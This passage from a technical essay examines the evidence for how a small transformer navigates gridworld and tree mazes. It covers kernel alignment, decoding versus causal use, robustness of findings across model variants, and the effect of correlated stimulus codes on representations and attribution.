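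Shuffling the states distinguishes the two codes, which had nearly equal kernel alignment scores. Three states have six possible orders. The codes at right angles score 0.92 in all six, so their score doesn't depend on which state is where. The straight line scores 0.93 in two orders, forwards and backwards, and 0.51 in the other four. Because even a perfect line matches its best score in a third of all shuffles, three states can never provide convincing evidence of a map, though 25 can.

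Gröger and colleagues applied their method to a well-known claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. Calibration reduced the correlation between the two kinds of model's kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated scores showed no systematic increase with model size. A measure based only on which items are nearest neighbours still showed the trend. Gröger and colleagues also warn that reporting the best layer inflates the score, since the maximum of several chance values tends to be higher than any one of them. This is a minor concern with only three layers.

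The rise in alignment with context is better evidence than any single score because it compares a model with itself, with the same width, maze and $\gamma$. A model whose states only become more distinct as it reads more memories would also show a rise, but only to about 0.54 on the grid. A score well above that requires neighbouring states to be closer together than distant ones. In the tree mazes, this structureless score is higher and the fitted kernel contains less of the maze, so Fang and Rajan's doubts seem right.

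### The same state in different mazes

Kernel alignment ignores rotation, so it could be high in every maze even if the model's map had a different orientation in each one. A map whose orientation changed whenever the stimuli did would be hard to decode with the model's fixed weights. Fang and Rajan therefore correlated the representation of a state in one maze with the representation of the same state in another, where its stimulus code is different.

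The paper reports that the model's representations align across environments. A state's vector depends partly on where the state is, not only on what the agent senses there. In the tree mazes, the alignment is strongest near the root (the entrance) and the leaves (the dead ends).

A model could produce this pattern without a full map of the maze. The root (the entrance) and the leaves (the dead ends) are easy to recognise from local evidence, because the entrance has nothing above it and a dead end has only one way out. A model could therefore represent all 64 dead ends almost identically and still show a high correlation for each one between mazes. To rule this out, one would compare the correlation for the same dead end in two mazes with the correlation for different dead ends in two mazes. If both were equally high, the model would be encoding the type of place rather than which dead end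 it is.

### Decoding and the two proposed algorithms

A linear decoder predicts some variable $y$, such as the distance to the goal, from a representation $h$ by a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = w^{T}h + b$$

The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to examples and then tests the predictions on examples from new mazes. New mazes are necessary because, with 512 dimensions and 25 states, a linear decoder can usually fit any labels within one maze, even random ones. The stimulus codes change in new mazes, so a decoder that succeeds there has to rely on a format that the mazes share.

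Fang and Rajan propose an algorithm for each kind of maze and use decoding to support it. For the gridworld, they propose that the model places the agent and the goal in a common space, computes the angle from the agent to the goal, and moves in roughly that direction. If the goal is three states to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, and the model can go right. Decoders can recover the angle to the goal from the model's activity.

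The angle from the agent to the goal depends only on those two positions, which would explain why memories between them seem to matter so little. The algorithm also needs an open grid, because a single wall could make the direct heading wrong.

Angles don't help in a tree maze, where a short route to a nearby dead end may start by going back towards the root. For these mazes, Fang and Rajan propose that the model tags the memory tokens on the path from the root to the reward. An agent on that path follows the tags to the reward. Anywhere else, the best move is back towards the root, because the agent has to leave its branch before it can enter the right one. As evidence, they show that whether a memory token lies on the path can be decoded from its representation. The model can compute the tags before the query arrives, which fits the claim that it stores intermediate results in its memory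 tokens.

If the reward is at a dead end, the path to it from the root contains only seven of the 127 states, and the default move, back towards the root, is correct at the other 120. A model without any tags would therefore choose correctly at about 94% of states, although it would never reach the reward. Decoding is similarly imbalanced, because only six of the tree's 126 connections are on the path. A decoder that always answered "not on the path" would be right about 95% of the time if the memories covered the tree evenly. Evidence for the tags therefore has to come from the few states and memories where they make a difference.

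How the model could compute the tags is less clear. The path has six links, and three layers are too few to pass a tag along it one link at a time. A memory token could attend directly to the memory of the reward and check whether its state lies above the reward's in the tree. That requires a fairly exact representation of position that includes all six turns, but the visible layout shows mainly two branches. Either the remaining turns are represented in directions with less variance, or the model computes the tags in some other way.

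### Value, and the gap between what is present and what is used

Another candidate, from Q-learning, is the value of a state, which is the long-run reward of its best action. On the grid, states more steps from the goal have lower values. Many algorithms choose moves by comparing the values of neighbouring states. Fang and Rajan decoded value in the gridworld, which looks like evidence that the model uses such an algorithm.

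A Euclidean version of value, based on straight-line distance to the goal, decodes better than true value, which depends on the number of steps. The difference shows up in states that are the same number of steps from the goal. With the goal in a corner, the next corner along one side and the centre of the grid are both four steps away, so their true values are equal. Their straight-line distances are 4 and about 2.8, so the Euclidean version ranks the centre higher. This ranking doesn't help an agent that moves only along rows and columns, but it follows from laying out the maze as a flat map.

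The simplest interpretation is that the model represents where the goal is and the decoder computes value from that. The two distances are hard to tell apart because their correlation is 0.97 over the 25 states when the goal is in a corner. Any model with a decent map would let a decoder predict value fairly well, whether or not the model itself computes value. Without the Euclidean comparison, the first result would probably have been taken as support for a familiar algorithm. Decoding the angle to the goal calls for the same caution, since the angle can also be computed from a map that contains the current state and the goal.

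In small transformers trained on other tasks, removing decodable information can have little effect on accuracy. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode how deeply each bracket was nested and how far it was from its partner. Removing the directions that encoded depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost none. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one point.

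When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the attention mechanism, they found that the same information did help direct attention to the right bracket. Information can therefore seem unused in one test but contribute in another, depending on where the researcher intervenes.

Language models can represent the layout of a grid and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models read walks over grids of words, and confirmed that the models' representations took on the grid's layout. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down, and asked them to apply it to another word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a 4 by 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori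 and colleagues call a representation inert if it is decodable but plays no causal role in the response.

Activity inside a model can affect its answer even when decoders recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, decoders recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activity flipped the answer. In the final layer, decoders read the count accurately from the parts of the image containing objects, but replacing the activity there did not change the answer.

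Unlike these language models, the maze model was rewarded only for navigating. This makes it less likely to contain a map it doesn't use, but averaging over neighbours could still produce one as a side effect. To find out whether the model uses the map, researchers have to interfere with the representation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how much performance on the main task drops. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the removal seldom affects only that property, and damage to neighbouring information can look like evidence that the property mattered.

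Replacing the information is often a better test than deleting it. In the gridworld, a researcher could take the part of the activity that encodes the angle in a run with the goal on the left and insert it into a run with the goal on the right. If the model then turned left, that would show that the angle affects its behavior, not just that a decoder can find it. Inserting only the value, with the angle unchanged, would test the rival explanation.

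## What it means for a finding to survive a change

All the results so far come from two trained networks, one for the gridworld and one for the tree mazes. To test how much the results depend on those networks' settings, Fang and Rajan trained variants, models with one or more settings changed from the baseline. They concluded that the changes made no meaningful difference. The strength of that conclusion depends on which findings they checked in which variants, and on what would have counted as a difference.

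### Sensitivity analysis and similar checks

Sensitivity analysis comes from mathematical modelling. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. The paper distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain the output is. For the maze study, the output is a conclusion, such as "the model does not plan a path at decision time", and the inputs are the choices behind it, such as width, depth, stimuli and training data. A full sensitivity analysis would show how strongly the conclusion depends on each choice.

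A more modest aim is to check whether the conclusion stays the same, which philosophers of science call robustness analysis. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) distinguishes changes to a model's parameter values, to its structural assumptions and to the whole modelling framework. All of Fang and Rajan's variants change a numerical setting, such as the number of layers. Putting the query token first would be closer to a structural change, and replacing the transformer with a recurrent network would be a change of framework.

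Several other checks look similar to sensitivity analysis. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a trained model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, which helps to tell these checks apart. Testing generalisation to new inputs means giving the same trained model new mazes, with all three fixed. Replication, in its simplest form, means training again with the same architecture and data but new initial weights. Sensitivity analysis deliberately changes the architecture or the data. Universality is a claim about a whole population of models, for instance that every transformer that learns these mazes solves them in the same way. A sensitivity analysis can provide evidence for universality, but only from a few models that are not a random sample of that population.

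A finding survives a change if researchers retrain the model with that change, repeat the analysis that produced the finding, and get the same result by a stated criterion. If they check only that the changed model trains as well as the baseline, they have tested its performance but not the finding.

### Levels of claim

"The result held in a larger model" can mean several things, because the maze study makes claims at different levels:

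- **A component in a given layer.** In the gridworld, masking the query token's attention to memories near the agent or the goal harms decisions in layer 2 but not in layers 1 or 3.
- **A pattern of scores.** Memories near the agent and the goal get high attribution, and those in between get little.
- **A representation.** In the tree mazes, the model's internal vectors for the states form two branches.
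- **An algorithm.** In the tree mazes, the model tags the memories on the path from the root to the reward, and moves towards the root by default.

A general claim about a model can survive a change that a more specific claim does not. In the three-layer model, the two branches are already roughly visible in the first layer. When Fang and Rajan trained a model with six layers, the first layer looked disorganised and the branches appeared in the middle layers instead. The claim that the model forms a branching representation therefore survived the change in depth, but the claim that the branches are visible in the first layer did not.

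The gridworld and tree models have the same attribution pattern, but Fang and Rajan propose that one model computes an angle to the goal and the other follows tags. If they are right, quite different algorithms can produce this pattern, so finding it again in a variant cannot establish that the variant uses the same algorithm as the baseline.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Trott proposes a finer set of comparisons for deciding whether two models have the "same" mechanism. The mechanisms may correspond in function (they do the same job), development (they appear at the same point in training), position (they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth), relations (they interact with other components in the same way) or configuration (they have a similar geometry in the weights or the activity). Trott treats function as the minimum, so two components that do different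 jobs are not the same mechanism, even if they are in the same layer.

Trott tried out part of this scheme on heads that attend to the previous token. Heads of this kind also figured in the explanation of how language models come to represent a grid of words. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $a_t$ be the share of its attention that a head pays from token $t$ to the one before it. The head's score is the average of these shares, leaving out the first token, which has nothing before it:

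$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

An attention head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott computed this score at 16 points in training for Pythia, a family of language models released with training checkpoints and several random seeds. The test covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds at each size.

Trott found that in all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly a thousand training steps, or about two billion tokens of text. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. Its location was much less consistent than its timing. Even among the smallest models, which differed only in their seed, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

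The correlations in timing are a little less striking than they look. The growth curves of models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes 0.95, but any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. As Trott acknowledges, the test also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. It therefore doesn't show whether the heads correspond in function, which is the only correspondence Trott considers essential.

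The result about position is still useful for the maze study. If a simple head can change layers when only the seed changes, we should not expect a claim like "layer 2 does this" to hold in a model with twice as many layers. A change in the computation's location is at most weak evidence against the proposed algorithm, but it means that a researcher has to search for the computation in each variant instead of looking only where the baseline had it.

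### What was repeated in each variant

Fang and Rajan report seven variants, all trained on tree mazes. They give training curves for all seven, showing loss and accuracy on the training and validation examples. They also repeated the attribution analysis and the main representation analyses (principal components, kernel alignment and correlation between mazes) for two of the variants.

| Variant | Baseline setting | Training curves | Attribution and representation |
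|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated stimuli | Nearby states have similar codes | Yes | Repeated |
| Width 1,024 | Width 512 | Yes | Not reported |
| Width 1,024 and 4 layers | Width 512 and 3 layers | Yes | Not reported |
| 6 layers | 3 layers | Yes | Repeated |
| Training set doubled | Original training set | Yes | Not reported |
| A tenth of the learning rate, no schedule | 0.0001, falling to 0.00001 | Yes | Not reported |
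| 250 epochs, one seed only | 50 epochs | Yes | Not reported |

They report no decoding or masking for any variant, and no variants at all for the gridworld.

According to the main text, none of the modifications in the appendix "meaningfully affected the results". Its examples are uncorrelated stimuli and extra layers, and the claim has some support for those two, although the appendix also describes differences. A reader could easily take the claim to cover all seven variants and all the main results, but the published evidence covers far less.

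Training curves are especially weak evidence in the tree mazes. Moving towards the root is nearly always correct there, so two models could have almost the same accuracy even if only one could find the reward.

The missing analyses are also the most important for the study's main conclusion, that the model stores intermediate results in its memory tokens. In the tree mazes, this conclusion rests on decoding the tags from those tokens and on a series of masks. The model's output did not change when Fang and Rajan let the query token in the last layer read only memories involving its own state, or when they narrowed these to memories on the path from root to reward, in either direction. The output got worse when they allowed only memories off the path. This is good evidence that the last layer relies on something stored in the path memories, but it comes from the three-layer baseline alone.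 The six-layer model might do the same, or it might use its extra layers to follow the path after the query arrives.

### From survival to trust

Suppose that the results had held in every variant. To conclude that the finding is due to the task, and that other models which learn the task will probably show it too, one would need four premises:

1. The researchers repeated the relevant analysis on each variant.
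2. The results matched the baseline's by a stated criterion.
3. The variants cover the choices that could matter.
4. The task explains the agreement better than the other features that all the variants share.

The table shows that the first premise holds for two of the seven variants if the claim is about attribution or representation, and for none if it is about the algorithm.

As for a criterion, Fang and Rajan mostly compare plots and describe them as similar. With uncorrelated stimuli, they found the branching layout less clear than in the baseline. They count this as agreement, and that may be reasonable, but they don't state how unclear the layout would have had to become to count as a failure. (Equivalence tests, covered later, are a way to fix such a limit in advance.)

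The criterion needs more than a numerical threshold, because some changes to a model also change how the measure behaves. On the 5 by 5 grid, random codes with more dimensions get higher kernel alignment, so a wider model could match the baseline's score with a worse map. When layers are added, the criterion also needs a rule for matching them, because nobody knows in advance which of six layers should correspond to the first of three, and a researcher who picks the best match afterwards has six chances to find one.

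### Combinations of changes

Whether the variants cover the choices that matter is partly a question of counting. Take the four changes to stimuli, width, depth and training data, and give each two settings: correlated or uncorrelated stimuli, width 512 or 1,024, three or six layers, and the original or doubled training set. There are $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Changing one factor at a time reaches the baseline and one variant for each factor, which makes 5 of the 16. Fang and Rajan trained all five, but they report attribution and representation for only three: the baseline, the model with uncorrelated stimuli and the six-layer model. (The variant with both greater width and more layers has four layers rather than six, so it is not one of the 16, and it has training curves only.)

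Researchers who change one factor at a time know what caused any change in the result. But they cannot detect an interaction, which occurs when changing two factors together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

The maze model offers a plausible way for this to happen. Suppose that the branching layout has two possible sources. The model could inherit it from the input, where nearby states have similar codes, or build it by mixing the codes of neighbouring states in an early layer. Uncorrelated stimuli remove the first source. Suppose also that a deeper model tends not to do the mixing, because it can get by without it. Let $u = 1$ if the stimuli are uncorrelated and $d = 1$ if the model has six layers, with both equal to 0 in the baseline. Whether the layout appears is then

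$$F(u,d) = 1 - ud$$

The baseline has the layout, since $F(0,0) = 1$. So does each single change, since $F(1,0) = F(0,1) = 1$. With both changes the layout disappears, since $F(1,1) = 0$. The size of the interaction is

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0) = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$$

A study that changes one factor at a time never measures $F(1,1)$. It would find the layout in every model it tested and conclude that neither stimuli nor depth matters, even though the layout depends on both. This is only an illustration, but the published results don't rule it out. Four factors have 11 possible interactions (six two-way, four three-way and one four-way), and changing one factor at a time measures none of them.

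Changing one factor at a time covers a rapidly shrinking share of the possible settings as the number of factors grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture those settings as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one factor at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every setting tested lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions, but only about 0.25 per cent in ten. Ten factors is a realistic number for the maze model, whose designers also had to choose the number of attention heads, dropout rate, learning rate, training length, token order and how the agent explores.

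A factorial design involves training models at combinations of settings, and training the full set is feasible for a network this small. A baseline tree model takes about an hour and a half to train on two graphics processors. If the larger depth and the larger dataset each double the training time, and the larger width quadruples it, then one run of each of the 16 combinations would take about 135 hours, or under six days. A well-chosen half of the combinations would be enough to show whether the effect of one factor tends to depend on the others, though not always which pair was responsible. Running several seeds per combination would multiply the training time, but analysing all the models is probably the greater obstacle.

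Testing all 16 combinations would still leave out the position of the query, which seems to be the choice most likely to affect the main conclusion. Every variant receives its query last, which favors computing things in advance. Training one model with the query first would probably test that conclusion better than doubling the width again.

### What the variants have in common

In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins addressed a version of this problem in biology. He recommended studying one phenomenon with several simplified models, and argued that if models with different false assumptions give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions.

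Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through a standard example. Let $V$ be the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, with

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate of capture and $b$ the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is $rb/m$. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. If the environment can support only $K$ prey, the ratio becomes $r\left(\frac{b}{m} - \frac{1}{aK}\right)$, which a pesticide also lowers, but the regular, endless cycles of the original model disappear. Adding the limit preserves one result and removes another,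 much as adding layers did in the maze model.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if we already know that one of the models is true. Otherwise the models may agree because they share a feature that the world lacks. Weisberg replies that robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim: other things being equal, a system with a certain structure will have a certain property. The analysis does not itself confirm anything, so confidence that the claim applies to real animals has to come from elsewhere, such as the past success of equations of this kind. Weisberg also requires the models to be varied enough that the result doesn't depend on which ones the researcher happened to pick.

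The objection applies to the maze study when researchers extend its findings to animals or to models that nobody has trained. It doesn't apply to findings about the six-layer model itself, because a trained network isn't a simplified description of another network, and researchers can observe directly whether it shows the attribution pattern. Fang and Rajan extend the findings to animals when they suggest that the pattern predicts which memories the hippocampus replays during a decision.

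Besides the task, their variants share an architecture, a training method and a method of analysis. All are transformers with the query last, and all learn to predict the best move from records of similar random exploration. The attribution scores use a reference input in which only the actions are set to zero, and the corridor example showed that this alone can produce low scores in the middle of a route. If it does so in the maze model, this pattern of low scores would survive changes in width, depth and stimuli because the reference input stayed the same. Philosophers call this illusory robustness, and the remedy would be to vary the reference input as well as the model.

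Some variants are more informative than others. Houkes and colleagues describe Jonah Schupbach's proposal that a robustness check is valuable when it eliminates a rival explanation. Uncorrelated stimuli do this fairly well, because they test whether the layout is merely inherited from the input. Lehtinen similarly argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that showing an assumption is unnecessary adds confidence only if there was real doubt about it beforehand. If everyone already expected width to be irrelevant, finding the same result at twice the width would add little confidence.

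### Solutions that ordinary training does not find

All the variants are trained in the ordinary way, and *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows how much that can matter. Qian and Pehlevan studied recurrent networks, which process a signal one time step at a time, on three tasks from neuroscience: adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, remembering the latest direction of each of three switches, and remembering an angle. For each task they trained 40 networks in the usual way, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. The networks consistently arrived at the same kind of solution, which stores information in stable patterns of activity.

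One might conclude that the tasks require this solution. To test that, Qian and Pehlevan trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the first. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error on the task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear function of the new network's activity can predict the old network's. They left out the part of the activity that directly determines the output, since two networks that both solve the task must agree there. After training one alternative, they could penalise resemblance to both earlier networks and train another.

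The penalised networks learned the tasks with activity that kept changing, often in oscillations, instead of settling into stable patterns. They usually did somewhat worse than the ordinary networks under the training conditions, but did better in some harder ones. One of them remembered angles more accurately than the ordinary networks when noise and memory demands were both high, but less accurately when the demands were low. The tasks therefore allow more than one solution, and the 40 ordinary networks had agreed because of how training works.

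The choice of similarity measure also matters for judging variants. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network can keep the original network's solution but add so much irrelevant activity that the kernel alignment between the two falls arbitrarily close to zero. Low alignment between a baseline and a variant therefore doesn't show that the variant has lost the baseline's solution. Qian and Pehlevan chose the direction of prediction in $S$ to avoid this problem.

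These were recurrent networks on simple tasks, so the result doesn't establish that the maze task has several good solutions. The alternatives also performed worse in ordinary conditions, so one could argue that the usual solution suits these tasks best. Even if the maze task has other solutions, transformers trained in the usual way may still tend to solve it by storing tags. But agreement among conventionally trained variants is much weaker support for the broader claim that any efficient learner would do so, including a mouse whose brain learns by other means.

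Researchers could add the same penalty to the maze model's loss. If the new model navigated as well as the baseline, but no decoder could find tags in its memory tokens and the masks had no effect there either, then the task would permit storing tags but not require it.

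## Removing the correlation between stimuli

In the baseline tree maze, nearby states have similar stimulus codes, so the input already contains part of the maze's layout. Fang and Rajan trained a variant without that similarity and repeated the attribution and representation analyses on it. This is their most important variant for the claim that the model works out the maze's layout, because it removes the most obvious other source of that information.

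### How nearby states come to look alike

To make the stimulus codes, Fang and Rajan start with an independent random vector for each state and then mix the vectors according to distance. Let $X$ be the table of random vectors, with one row per state, and let

$$M_{ij} = \sigma^{D_{ij}}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the number of steps between states $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The codes are the rows of $MX$. Each state's code is therefore its own random vector, plus $\sigma$ times the vector of each neighbour, plus $\sigma^2$ times the vector of each state two steps away, and so on.

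Take three states in a line again, with random vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The codes are

$$A = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{4}c, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}a + b + \tfrac{1}{2}c, \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{4}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + c$$

The random vectors are unrelated, so on average two codes are similar only because of the vectors they share. For $A$ and $B$ these contribute $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8} = 1.125$. The expected squared lengths are 1.3125 for $A$ and $C$ and 1.5 for $B$, so the expected similarity of neighbours is about $1.125/\sqrt{1.3125 \times 1.5} \approx 0.80$. For $A$ and $C$, the two ends, it is $0.75/1.3125 \approx 0.57$. Well inside a large binary tree, the figures are almost the same, 0.80 and 0.55. When $\sigma$ is 0, each state keeps its own random vector and the expected similarity is zero.

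| $\sigma$ | Neighbours | Two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Fang and Rajan do not appear to give the baseline's $\sigma$, so it is hard to know how much the variant changes the input. Two random vectors with 10 entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.3$ by chance, either positively or negatively. If the baseline had $\sigma = 0.1$, its neighbours would be less alike than that, and setting $\sigma$ to 0 would hardly change the input. If the baseline $\sigma$ were 0.5 or above, setting it to 0 would change the input a great deal.

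The paper also gives the size of the random table as $N$ by $N$, which is inconsistent with the codes' length of 10 entries. For $N$ states, a table of that size would produce codes with 25 entries on the grid and 127 in the tree. The table was presumably $N$ by 10, but anyone trying to reproduce the stimuli would have to guess.

Even uncorrelated codes can be similar by chance. If the random entries follow a normal distribution, about a dozen of the tree's 8,001 pairs of states will have a similarity above 0.8. Which pairs these are doesn't depend on the maze and changes with every new set of stimuli. With $\sigma = 0.5$, by contrast, the states with the most similar codes tend to be neighbours. Removing the correlation therefore makes it easier to tell a state from its neighbours, and also removes the hint about where it is.

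### Inherited or built

A network can contain a map of its input without having learned it. Many layers keep similar inputs similar even when their weights are random, so if the codes mirror the maze, the internal vectors probably will too. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found an extreme case in image recognition. The kernel alignment between networks with random weights was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images, because both random networks preserved the similarities among the images. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, adds that features that tend to occur together in the inputs can also inflate kernel alignment.

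The same effect could be large in the maze. On the 5 by 5 grid with $\sigma = 0.5$, kernel alignment with the maze would be roughly 0.75 for the raw 10-dimensional codes, against roughly 0.3 for uncorrelated codes and 0.88 for a perfect flat map. Fang and Rajan's comparison with the raw input can show that the model adds to the alignment already in the codes, but not whether it could have produced a layout without correlated codes. With uncorrelated codes, any layout has to come from the memory tokens, which record which states are next to each other.

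In the variant, the tree's two main branches still separate in the first layer, although Fang and Rajan describe the structure as less clear than before. The separation is good evidence against the idea that the structure is inherited entirely from the stimuli, because the model can recover at least the first fork of the maze from remembered steps alone. The loss of clarity suggests that some of the clarity in the baseline came from the stimuli, so the baseline plots probably overstate how much of the layout the model computes itself.

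Language models can also organise their representations around a graph that is unrelated to the meanings of their input words. In the experiments with random walks over words, Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, chose familiar words whose meanings had nothing to do with their positions in the graph. For one layout, a ring, they replaced the continuous walk with random pairs of neighbouring words, which are close to what a memory token contains. The representations still came to follow the graph. In similar tests by Lepori and colleagues, the map formed early and then deteriorated for some combinations of model and layout.

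But a model can compute a layout without using it to do the task. ICLR Blogposts switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B while the model read random walks over a 4 by 4 grid of words. Without the 32 heads that attended most strongly to the previous word, the grid layout broke up. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, which look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current word, the layout stayed intact but accuracy fell from about 0.90 to about 0.40. In a follow-up test, one round of averaging neighbours, as in the earlier example with three states, turned 16 random vectors into a clear 4 by 4 layout.

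This kind of mixing could explain the two branches in the maze variant. The halves of the tree meet only at the entrance, so if the model repeatedly averaged each state with its neighbours, states would blend almost entirely with others in their own half. The first fork would then become visible in a plot before the later ones. Using uncorrelated stimuli rules out the possibility that the model just copies the layout from its input, but it doesn't show whether the layout is a map that guides decisions or a by-product of attending to adjacent states.

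In a harder test, a researcher could generate correlated codes as in the baseline and then shuffle them among the states, so that similar codes belonged to places that were usually far apart. The model's layout would follow the codes if it was inherited from them, and the maze if it was built from the memories. Park and colleagues' use of words comes fairly close to this test, because words have similarities of their own from pretraining.

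The lack of gridworld variants is a serious gap, because the gridworld is where Fang and Rajan found the detailed map that their angle-based algorithm needs. A coarse two-branch layout in another maze can't replace a test of that map.

### The same state in different mazes

Fang and Rajan also found that the alignment between representations of the same state in different mazes looked similar with uncorrelated stimuli. At first sight, removing the correlation could not have changed this result, because they draw new random vectors for every maze, so a state's code in one maze is unrelated to its code in another, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

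The mixing does leave one trace of position that is common to all mazes, though, because it affects the length of the codes. In the three-state example, the middle code is longer than the other two on average because more of the codes mixed into it come from nearby states. The same happens in the tree. With $\sigma = 0.5$, and measured in the same units, the expected squared length is about 1.4 at a dead end and about 2.4 halfway down. Unless Fang and Rajan rescaled the codes afterwards, code length alone is a noisy cue that a place is a dead end, and dead ends are among the places where the baseline's alignment was strongest. Uncorrelated codes all have the same expected length, so the variant removes this cue. The alignment remained, so code length is unlikely to explain it, although the model may still be recognising a type of place.

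### Memories that stand in for one another

The attribution result also held without the correlation, with scores still concentrated on memories near the query and near the goal. The correlation poses a different problem here because it can make several memories partly interchangeable, and attribution methods then divide the score among them.

The reference input in this study differs from the real one only in its actions, so the stimulus codes receive no attribution. They can still affect which actions receive it, by steering attention. Suppose that a head's score for a memory is five times the similarity between the query's code and the memory's, and that the context holds one memory each for the agent's present state, a neighbouring state and a state two steps away. With similarities of 1, 0.80 and 0.57, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. With uncorrelated codes, and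 ignoring chance overlap, the first memory gets 0.99 and each of the others less than 0.01. With correlated codes, then, a model that used attention only to look up its present state would also read the actions stored for the neighbouring state, and those actions would receive attribution. High attribution near the query could therefore be a side effect of imprecise matching.

The variant removes most of the blurring, and the concentration near the query remains. This is probably the clearest gain from the comparison, since it makes it more likely that the model uses the memories near the query because they are close in the maze rather than because they look alike.

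Credit can also become too thin to notice. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, proved that when a model depends only on the largest of several redundant inputs, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives them all equal scores. Consider

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3) + 0.4\,x_4$$

with every input equal to 1. The first three inputs get a third each and $x_4$ gets 0.4, so $x_4$ ranks first. Yet removing $x_4$ lowers the output by 0.4, while removing the other three together lowers it by 1. Axiotis and colleagues' remedy is to choose the top-scoring input, fix it at its real value and compute the scores again. Once one of the three redundant inputs has been fixed, the others drop to zero, which exposes them as substitutes. One could do the same with the maze model's memories.

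In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in long documents that state the same fact more than once, for instance in a chart and again in the text. They scored passages with a method that removes random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the changes in output. When a fact was repeated, the passage that the benchmark listed as its source scored about a third as high as listed passages did for facts stated only once. All the copies together scored about as high as a single passage that had no copies.

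Masking has the same weakness. Yuan and colleagues covered the listed passage and asked four models the question again. Of the originally correct answers, between 41 and 56% stayed correct under that mask but failed once every known copy was covered. Masking only the listed passage would have missed that these answers depended on the fact it contained, because the models could still find that fact in other copies. The comparison with the maze is loose, since the documents repeat a fact outright, while neighbouring states only have similar codes. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) recommends scoring related inputs as a group, and in the maze the natural group would be all the memories involving one state.

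Grouping would be worth doing even with uncorrelated stimuli, because a wandering agent revisits states. In an unbiased random walk, the time spent in a state is proportional to its number of connections, so in the long run the agent visits a junction with three connections three times as often as a dead end. If credit is split among the repeated records of a junction, each record scores low. The states between two dead ends are all junctions or the entrance, so this alone could lower the scores in the middle of a route, whatever the value of $\sigma$, unless the analysis adds up the scores for each state.

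### What a correlated context teaches

Correlation also affects how much a model can learn from a context of a given length. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for linear regression. The model receives $\ell$ examples, each an input vector $x_a$ with a label $y_a = x_a^{T}w + \varepsilon_a$, where $w$ is a hidden vector that changes from task to task and $\varepsilon_a$ is noise with variance $\rho$. It then predicts the label of a new input, the query.

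Most theory assumes that the examples are independent. Letey and colleagues let them be correlated, with $K_{ab}$ the correlation between the inputs at positions $a$ and $b$. In their experiments it decays with the distance between positions, as $K_{ab} = e^{-|a-b|/\xi}$. If the query is independent of the context, the correlated examples are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

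$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell, \qquad k_2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)}{\ell}$$
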